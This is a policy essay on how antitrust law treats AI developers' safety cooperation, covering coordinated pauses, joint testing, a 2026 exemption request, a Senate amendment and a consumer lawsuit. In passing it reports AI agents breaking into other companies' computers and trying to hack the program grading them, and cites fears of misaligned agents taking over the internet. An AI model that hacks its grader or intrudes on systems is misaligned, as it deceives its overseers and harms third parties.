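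The society later wrote that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. The society's own investigation cleared everyone without discovering the vice president's part in the letter. The Supreme Court held the society liable even if its officials had acted only for their own benefit. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the society would benefit from remaining ignorant of what they did. The same liability would give an AI standards body a reason to stop a developer's employees from ruling on a competitor's model.

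The danger was more plausible in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Scientists had some reason to fear that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's panels still approved the proposal and sent it to a vote at the annual meeting.

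Steel manufacturers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits how and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still found Allied liable for subverting the process, and set damages at $3.8 million before tripling. A sincere belief that a product is dangerous is therefore no defense for a company that rigs the process for judging its safety. The association approved plastic for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

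The Court said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and if the procedures prevent interested members from biasing them. A panel of independent scientists that tests models for specific dangers would fit this description fairly well, but a committee of companies that sell closed models would fit it badly if it voted on whether open-weight models were acceptable.

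### Why lobbying is safer than agreeing

Allied argued that the law protected its campaign because governments routinely adopt the code. The protection it claimed comes from *Noerr*, a 1961 Supreme Court case in which trucking companies sued railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. Competitors may petition the government together, even for a law that would ruin a rival. The Court explained in Allied's case that if officials pass the law, the companies that asked for it are immune from antitrust liability for its effects. But the fire association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result, so the protection did not apply.

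Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress for the strictest possible safety law. They could also request an antitrust exemption, as long as the request was not a sham. They would not have this immunity if they privately adopted the same rules and hoped that Congress would copy them later. The Court reasoned that a government presumably acts in the public interest, and a private company in its own. People who worry about regulatory capture may find this too generous to governments, but voters can at least remove legislators who pass a bad law.

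### A coordinated pause in four versions

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing AI development when a model proves dangerous. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after someone had investigated the danger and the developers had met safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead examined how antitrust law would apply to each.

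Voluntary pausing, in which each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, even if several companies make the same choice. Anthropic's six-week training delay was one such decision. But companies still have to be careful about what they propose to one another, because the FTC has sometimes acted against invitations to collude that nobody accepted, including one that the marketing company Valassis made on a call with investors. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement would give the FTC a much weaker case, since it was part of a public argument about policy and proposed no specific terms.

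An agreement to pause work is far riskier under antitrust law. Under the contract, developers would have their models tested, tell one another about failures, and stop certain work until it was safe to resume. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output and find it illegal without considering the safety reason for it.

In Alaga and Schuett's third version, each developer signs a separate contract with a mutual auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a dangerous result, including one from another company's model. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, especially if the auditor were independent and the tests left little to anyone's discretion. The companies could ask a court to apply the rule of reason by analogy with sports leagues, whose teams have to agree on rules before they can sell a game. The analogy is imperfect because a company can sell an AI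 model without its rivals' cooperation. If each developer signed only because it knew the others would, a court could also infer an agreement among them despite the separate contracts.

Finally, developers would not violate antitrust law by pausing if a law required it. Informal encouragement from officials would protect them much less. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and held that the companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

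The pauses most likely to work are also the most exposed to antitrust liability. A company that stops alone may fall behind, so developers would want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that those features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it has a similar problem, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist another company without that company's consent.

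Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the companies would still have to show that the pause benefits competition. The engineers' case suggests that needing time to make the models safe would not count as such a benefit.

### Shared safety testing

Most joint safety work is much easier to defend. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Neither company agreed to sell less or charge more. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most collaboration of this kind, including joint testing and sharing incident reports.

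Testing unreleased models is riskier than testing public ones because the testers learn what a competitor is about to sell, and perhaps when. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models. But both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to hide new products from a rival, so their choice is weak evidence that antitrust law deters safety work. Companies can reduce the risk by hiring an outside evaluator to test both models and tell each company only about dangers, not prices, release dates or product plans.

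Companies seem unsure what antitrust law lets them share. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect people who copy a model by collecting its outputs. The three companies were uncertain how much they could legally tell one another. Preventing such copying protects the companies' revenue as well as the public, so officials should not assume that everything the companies call safety cooperation is mainly about safety.

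The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports that some antitrust experts saw a Section 1 risk even in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations early access to Mythos. Sharing a tool so that companies can repair their own software is easy to justify, but the risk would be greater if the members also agreed on which competitors to leave out. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives developers more room to work together on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests.

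### The research statute

Congress has already made joint research less risky. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on research, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, and they may recover their legal fees if they win.

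The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers could probably use it to design tests for deceptive models. It protects people who make or carry out a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. It also excludes exchanges of price and cost information that the project doesn't need, agreements that divide up a market, and most agreements that restrict what the participants sell.

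A coordinated pause would probably fall under that last exclusion. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with a transparent process and outside review. But the statute requires courts to consider the factors "affecting competition". If Congress only added pauses to the list of protected activities, courts would judge them under the rule of reason, and developers could still lose under *Professional Engineers*. The amendment would also have to require courts to count a reduction in danger as a benefit.

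A 2015 cybersecurity law exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging information about cyber threats. It did not cover agreements to delay a product. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

### The withdrawn guidelines

Between 2000 and 2024, companies could also consult Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered research projects if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A joint project by the leading frontier developers would have had trouble qualifying for either.

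The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer offered reliable guidance for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner. Later, as chairman, he said in an FTC announcement that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". The same announcement opened a public inquiry into new guidance. It asked about topics including joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and labor agreements, but did not list AI safety.

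The inquiry began on February 23, 2026, and the agencies extended the comment deadline to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. CEI asked for a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security. It noted that a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity remains in force but concentrates on technical details such as suspicious internet addresses and does not adequately cover newer problems such as ways around a model's safeguards. ICLE wanted a higher market-share limit of 25 percent for research, and favorable treatment for safety standards open to everyone on equal terms.

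New guidelines would help companies predict what federal enforcers will do, but they would not bind judges, states or private plaintiffs. Most experts in the Chamber's November survey still preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without waiting for guidelines. The letter tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department told Avanci, which licenses patents for connected cars, that its plan for 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition. AI developers could request a letter about a proposed exchange of test results. Officials could judge a specific proposal like this more easily than a general request for permission to cooperate on safety.

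### Google, Anthropic and the partnership reviews

A company can also break antitrust law without agreeing to restrain output. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. AI companies could have cited safety research in several recent cases about their size and alliances if they believed courts would reward it, but they relied mainly on other arguments.

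In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then proposed remedies that included making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. In a filing in early 2025, Anthropic argued that a forced sale would depress its value, make it harder to raise money and help its larger competitors, including Google. A defender of Anthropic could add that a company with less money does less safety research, but Anthropic's argument about capital and competition was simpler, and antitrust law already recognized it. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

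OpenAI had the opposite interest, because it wanted help competing with Google. One of its executives testified that access to Google's search data would let it improve ChatGPT faster, and that OpenAI would be interested in buying the Chrome browser if the court forced a sale. Google did make a kind of safety argument, but it was about the risk to users' privacy and security from selling Chrome and sharing data, not about preventing an AI catastrophe.

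In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome but required it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He addressed the security risk by requiring those competitors to meet security standards, rather than denying them the data altogether.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about their AI partnerships. The staff report of January 2025 found that the cloud companies had gained rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the AI developers had agreed to spend much of the invested money on their partners' computing services. The staff's competition concerns were that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and talent, make it hard for developers to change partners, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. The report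 offered no exemption for partnerships that paid for safety research.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed several similar partnerships in 2024 and 2025. It decided it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's investment in Mistral or Amazon's in Anthropic. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. None of these decisions depended on whether a partnership made AI safer, so they don't show how the CMA would treat a well-supported safety argument.

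AI companies have thus seldom used safety to defend their investments and partnerships in these proceedings. They have mainly used it to ask for permission to cooperate, and *Professional Engineers* is the greatest obstacle to that argument.

### European law

The European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements explicitly covers agreements to limit production or "technical development", a description that fits a coordinated pause fairly well. But European law allows an agreement if the companies can prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 percent can qualify for this exemption automatically, and ICLE notes that successful projects keep it for two years if they grow past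 the limit.

European judges have sometimes been more willing than Stevens to accept a public purpose. In 2002 the European Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court made clear that this reasoning cannot save an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, and a pause might well be one. Developers would then have to prove that consumers benefited. That might be easier in Europe than in the United States, because under European guidelines some benefits to society count if they also reach customers in the market concerned.

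A European cartel case gives officials a reason to read safety agreements closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they had assured one another that they would not compete by doing so. Frontier AI developers could weaken safety research in the same way if they agreed on a common standard and promised not to exceed it.

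## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to slow down together

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, so the signers were not yet asking for a slowdown. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, his predecessor.

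OpenAI backed the letter in a statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company thought AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to slow that development down, and it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios. None of this needed an antitrust exemption, because competitors can develop ways to check one another's training runs without agreeing to train less.

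In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown that would start immediately. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been improving drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

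He also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would be far more valuable now because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His case therefore depends on what the companies do with the time, which an official can check more easily than a forecast about the internet.

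### What Amodei asked for

The essay's plan has three steps, and the request for an antitrust exemption concerns the second. The first step, admitting outside evaluators, needs no exemption, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver. In the third step, governments would negotiate with authoritarian countries.

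The word "unchecked" could allow two different agreements. In the first, developers would agree that nobody trains a stronger model until evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards are adequate. The companies would still compete, because one that solved its safety problems quickly could move ahead quickly. In the second, they would agree that nobody improves by more than a certain amount each year, however safe its models are. Amodei's description of pacing favors the first, since he wants companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and says that pacing does not mean halting training. But a limit on the rate of progress sounds more like the second, which is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

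An American waiver would also cover only American law. A pact that slowed the models sold to European customers could still break European competition law, and Constantin noted that the companies had nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver. Congress therefore could not by itself remove the legal risk to the companies of Amodei's second step.

### Why a company that slows alone gains little

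Axios compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The table gives hypothetical gains and losses for two developers that are about equally advanced, in billions of dollars compared with a full race, with developer A's result first.

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
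| **A races** | 0, 0 | +8, −10 |
| **A slows** | −10, +8 | +3, +3 |

If B races, A loses $10 billion by slowing and nothing by racing. If B slows, A gains $3 billion by slowing too, but $8 billion by racing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each misses the $3 billion it would have gained if both had slowed. The public also gains little if only A slows, because B's dangerous model still arrives on schedule.

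Two sellers who would both like to charge more face the same dilemma, because each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in it because customers benefit, so the dilemma doesn't show that developers deserve an exemption. Officials also need to know where the $3 billion comes from. If it comes from avoiding security disasters, outsiders gain along with the companies. If the companies save it by buying fewer chips and putting off improvements that customers would have paid for, it is much like a cartel's profit. A real slowdown would probably produce some of both.

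The table also exaggerates the problem for a company with a clear lead. A developer six months ahead can give up three months and still have the best model. Developers also choose repeatedly, so they can watch one another and slow down step by step, each continuing to slow down only while the others do. This needs no agreement, and embedded evaluators would make it easier by confirming who had slowed down. The arrangement would be fragile, since one company's doubts could restart the race. But it would still have some value, and refusing an exemption would not necessarily mean a race at full speed.

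### What officials answered

The government had given its view of competition in AI well before Amodei's essay. In March, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said concentration did not seem to be a problem because the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". He also welcomed how their models overtook one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). An agreement on speed could end much of that overtaking. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information and collaborating, as Semafor reported in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

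Altman supported Amodei's call on September 12 and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Three days later Ferguson, the FTC chair, responded at Georgetown University. He said that if companies came to Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". Ferguson was giving only his personal opinion, but Godoy described the remarks as the first public indication of the administration's view. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* described his remarks as questioning the companies' sincerity.

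Two Republican senators were blunter the same day, at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the director of the FBI. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reprinted Politico's account. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused the companies of trying to "lock in our monopoly status", as he imagined them putting it. He added, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." Josh Hawley said he would never consent to exempting "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history so that they could collude.

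Cruz's advice is good for a company that fears its own next model, since antitrust law does not stop it from shelving that model, but it is less helpful to a company that fears a competitor's. Hawley's objection is about power, but his count of three or four companies also raises a practical problem. If Baasch was right that there were at least five frontier developers, a pact among three or four would leave at least one free to race.

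The companies kept asking, and by October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360. The Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging". Only Congress could also have protected the companies from suits by states and customers.

### The exemption in the defense bill

Some senators had been more receptive before the subject became so controversial. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment on July 13, two weeks before the employees' letter. Its text is in the Congressional Record (2026), on the pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801*. The Senate ordered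 the amendment "to lie on the table", which means it remained available for later consideration, not that it was rejected.

The amendment would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk in good faith and only to deal with that risk. It would also protect exchanges to coordinate a delay or other limit on the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before coordinating a delay, companies would have to notify the Attorney General in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

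The drafters defined the risks fairly precisely. The risks include AI that substantially helps someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure, or escapes the control of the people responsible for it. AI that improves itself also counts if this creates a reasonable risk of one of those outcomes. Theft by certain foreign countries and copying a model by collecting its outputs count too. Because copying is included, the amendment would settle some of the companies' doubts about what they may tell one another about it.

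The word "narrow" fits the amendment's provisions on information better than its provisions on delay. Amodei's main worry is AI that speeds up its own development, which the amendment lists as a covered risk. Three developers could probably notify the Attorney General that automated research had become dangerous and that they planned to limit the training of their next models. That is close to the second step of Amodei's plan, which Cruz and Hawley rejected in September.

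The protection would be weaker than the companies might like, because they could use it only as an affirmative defense, which a defendant raises after being sued and has to prove. They would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith, and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the information or assistance had served another purpose. Suppose two developers delay a pair of models for 60 days because both can help design a pathogen. If an executive had written in an email that the delay would also let the sales team clear its backlog, a plaintiff would read that email to the jury as evidence for Ferguson's doubts about sincerity.

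Other details should worry an enforcer. Under the amendment, companies would have to notify the Attorney General to get the exemption for a delay, but they wouldn't need approval. The amendment would also shield the notices from disclosure. That could be sensible when a notice describes how a model helps make a weapon, but it would keep customers and competitors from learning what the companies agreed to.

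The amendment's explicit warning against price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing and boycotts applies only to the half about exchanging information. A company that fixed prices under cover of a delay would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. Boycotts are a harder case because a joint refusal to release a model can look like one. That may be why the drafters left the warning out of the half about delays, but the omission could also tempt the companies to treat an outsider badly in the name of safety.

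A plaintiff could also argue that the delay itself remains illegal, because the text, read literally, protects only the exchange of information and assistance for coordinating it. The requirement to give notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that the drafters meant to protect both. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

### The consumers' lawsuit

While officials debated whether to permit an agreement to slow AI development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had already made one. The plaintiffs in the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* on September 20. They can point in particular to Amodei's written statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver,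 and to Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Both remarks can have innocent meanings, although together they can sound like a confession, since one executive says the plan would be illegal without permission and the other says he will go ahead anyway. Someone who asks for permission to make an agreement usually implies that he has not made it yet. Altman may have meant that his company would slow down on its own, which doesn't require a waiver. The case could depend on whether the four companies decided separately or jointly.

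Supreme Court precedents point both ways. In 2007 the Court ruled against telephone customers who claimed that the regional companies descended from the Bell System had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. It held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behavior is not enough. The customers had also quoted a chief executive who said that invading a neighbor's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The justices looked at the full news report and found that he had also given an ordinary business reason. A judge who reads all of Amodei's essay will likewise find more context, including a request to the government and a commitment that Anthropic made alone.

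The consumers can cite a 1939 case in reply. A Texas cinema chain had sent film distributors a letter that proposed restrictions on cheaper theaters and named every recipient. The distributors complied, and the Court inferred an agreement among them without proof that they had discussed it with one another. Amodei's essay was likewise a public invitation to a small group of identifiable companies. Altman answered it within days, and Musk also responded favorably, as Karpf noted. The comparison is weakest on terms, because the cinema chain specified a minimum ticket price, while the companies have not specified which model each would delay or for how long in the statements quoted so far.

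Customers would also have to show that the alleged agreement injured them. They might argue that they paid full price for a chatbot that would otherwise have been better. To calculate the loss, an expert would have to estimate how good a model would have been if its developer had not slowed down, and how much less the existing one was worth.

The suit gives some support to the companies' claim that antitrust law discourages them from cooperating, since a public discussion was enough to get them sued. But it doesn't show that the discussion was illegal, because anyone can file a suit and large companies are sued often.

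### Guidance instead of an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse but still proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provided better leadership. One can therefore distrust the companies' motives and still support supervised talks between them.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One conceded that without an exemption, companies might avoid cooperation that would help competition, but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". At least one disagreed and would have accepted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing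 a slippery slope otherwise.

Most of the experts preferred guidance, which could include prompt replies to companies that ask about a specific plan. Guidance would suit joint testing and warnings about dangerous models, but it is a poor answer to the Chamber's question. If the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, the agencies cannot change that by publishing guidelines. The expert who raised the decision also voted for guidance, which makes sense for cooperation that needs no such weighing but not for a pact to hold models back. Such a pact would need Congress to pass either an exemption or a law that requires the slowdown. The expert who preferred regulation in advance argued that major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe. Another expert thought a business review letter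 would suit the problem but wished for more confidence in "today's antitrust agencies".

### Whom the slowdown would bind

Critics say a slowdown would protect the leading companies from challengers. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders down. Either could be true, depending on the form of the limit and whether it applies to trailing companies.

Suppose an unrestricted developer improves by one point a month, and the leader has 100 points and a challenger has 94. The table shows their scores after a year under four arrangements. The last column shows how much longer the challenger would need, under the same arrangement, to reach the leader's year-end score.

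| Arrangement | Leader | Challenger | Challenger's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 112 | 106 | 6 months |
| Leader at half speed, challenger unrestricted | 106 | 106 | None |
| Both at half speed | 106 | 100 | 12 months |
| Neither may pass 106 | 106 | 106 | None |

A limit that halves everyone's speed doubles the leader's advantage in time, because the challenger has the same distance to cover. A ceiling on capability eliminates that advantage, even if the leader's model reaches the same level after a year under either policy. Real progress is less regular, and challengers can often catch up faster by learning from the leader's published work. But the two policies differ enough that an official should ask which one a company has in mind. In his essay, Amodei calls for limits on the rate of progress and promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf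 pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

That is a reason for suspicion, though Altman's and Musk's support makes it less likely that the plan mainly preserves Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome a permanent second place. But all of these companies are established, and they could disagree about who should be first while still sharing an interest in keeping a sixth or seventh developer far behind.

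The safety benefit also depends on the challengers. If only the leader slows down, the challenger continues at full speed and eventually overtakes it. The challenger then reaches each new level six months later than the leader would have, so the slowdown gives the public at most six more months, however long the leader keeps it up. A longer delay requires binding the challenger too, which would protect the leader.

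An exemption alone would do less to keep challengers out than the phrase "moat-digging" suggests, because an agreement binds only the companies that sign it. That could change if outsiders faced expensive rules, as Ferguson warned, or if the signers controlled something outsiders need. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI developers. If a pact let its members refuse to supply anyone who would not slow down, they could impose the limit on a challenger that had never agreed to it. They might defend the refusal as a way to limit dangerous training, and the part of the Schiff-Banks amendment that covers delays has no explicit warning against boycotts.

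## Where the Bell Labs comparison holds and where it fails

AT&T defended a monopoly that regulators protected, while frontier AI developers compete with one another. Anyone who compares them has to say which part of AT&T's position the AI developers share.

### Market position

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. AT&T considered its business a natural monopoly, according to the history website Bunk. The claim was plausible for local service, because a second company had to run a second set of wires past the same houses. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* gives this as the reason each area tended toward a single network. But AT&T's monopoly extended well beyond local service. The proposed settlement that Greene reviewed in 1982 limited the separated local companies to natural monopoly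 services and left long-distance calls and equipment to competition.

Scholars disagree about whether AI is a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward one, and wanted antitrust authorities to keep it open to challengers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, set out the arguments for the idea and then reject it. One argument is that training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, much as a railroad is expensive to build and cheap to run. Another is that a company with more users can collect more data, build a better model and attract still more users. Some antitrust scholars add that the industry is already too concentrated.

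The argument that training costs make AI a natural monopoly is easy to overrate. Suppose training a leading model costs $5 billion a year and customers spend $100 billion a year on AI. A second developer duplicates $5 billion of work, so customers come out ahead if competition lowers prices by more than 5 percent. If training cost $50 billion, competition would have to lower prices by more than half, and the argument would be much stronger. A second AI model also doesn't make the first one less useful, whereas two unconnected telephone networks each reached only some of the people a customer wanted to call.

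The argument from user data is better, but several frontier developers are still competing for the lead.

### Money and duties

AT&T's subscribers could not switch to another phone company, and regulators let AT&T charge them for research. Nobody has to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI, and both depend on investors. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* describes a loop in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI developers that are also their cloud customers. This makes the developers more like Lucent, which owned Bell Labs during the telecommunications boom, than like the Bell System. If investors lose confidence, research that leads to no product will be an obvious thing to cut.

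Captive customers may still pay for part of the AI boom through their electricity bills. Tech Policy Press warns that households in Virginia and the Carolinas could face higher prices if power companies plan for AI demand that never appears, and suggests separating the regulated utility business from speculative data-center projects. Captive customers would be paying the subsidy, as they did with AT&T, but it would support data centers rather than research.

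In return for its protected position, AT&T had to serve the public at prices that officials approved. A frontier developer chooses its customers, sets its own prices and can withdraw a product whenever it likes. Its main safety duties under American law are to publish certain documents and report serious incidents. Frontier developers have neither AT&T's protection nor its obligations, and an antitrust exemption would give them some of that protection before anyone had settled what obligations should come with it.

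AT&T's duties would suit AI badly anyway. Price control is of little use while several developers compete for the same customers, and a duty to serve everyone could make AI more dangerous. A telephone company should not choose which conversations to carry, but an AI developer required to serve every lawful customer could not have withheld Mythos from general release while other companies repaired their software.

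### What the research produced

The transistor and information theory were useful outside AT&T's network, whereas much of the developers' safety research concerns the risks of their own products. Research into why Claude broke into other companies' computers, for example, is needed only because Anthropic built Claude. Safety research can still benefit outsiders, since a method for detecting deception in one model may work on another. But part of the research's value comes from reducing a danger that the company doing it helped create, and it is odd to reward a company for that as one might for inventing the transistor.

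Safety research also involves a conflict of interest that Bell's physicists did not have. A safety researcher's most important discovery may be a reason not to sell the company's new model, while the physicists could publish a discovery about semiconductors without raising doubts about the safety of telephones.

A monopoly can also withhold its inventions. In *Captured Innovation*, Showalter and Edelson (2025) found that technology monopolists do innovate, but keep inventions that threaten their business off the market or release them in a weakened form. In the 1930s, for example, a Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine that used magnetic recording, but AT&T did not sell it to the public.

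Anthropic held back Mythos too, but it expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Competition limits how long a company can withhold an invention. This limit helps the public when the company is withholding the invention to protect an old product, but hurts the public when the invention really is dangerous.

### The closer likeness is to network harm

The safety argument resembles AT&T's warnings about other manufacturers' equipment more than its praise of Bell Labs. When AT&T cited Bell Labs in its defense, it asked officials to value the good the company did, and that argument would have been just as strong if every competitor's product had been harmless. In its warnings about equipment, AT&T said that an outsider's product could injure people who had never bought it. AI developers similarly warn that one careless company's model could attack a hospital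 that has no dealings with that company, or that anyone could misuse a model whose weights are public. In both disputes, the companies giving the warning compete with the companies they warn about, and know more about the technology than the officials who have to judge the warning.

One difference favors the AI companies. AT&T required a protective device for its competitors' equipment but not for its own. Anthropic says that its own models are dangerous, has reported their break-ins, and proposes tests that it would have to pass. A company's warning is more credible when it also covers the company's own products. But rules based on such a warning can still burden competitors more, for example if a publisher of open weights cannot follow them.

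### What an inspector can measure

The FCC could replace AT&T's ban with certification because engineers could specify the harms they feared. For hazardous voltage, for example, a rule can set the maximum a device may put on the line, and an inspector can check a sample with a meter. The result applies to every unit built to the same design. If the inspector makes a mistake, the telephone company can disconnect the device, and the damage is probably limited to a few lines.

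Evaluators can do something similar for some AI dangers. They can ask a model to break into a standard set of computers and count how often it succeeds, or test whether it gives useful advice about making a known pathogen. Officials could then set a limit. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a low voltage, because someone may get much better results from the same model next month with a better prompt or tools. Also, no one can disconnect a model once its developer has published the weights.

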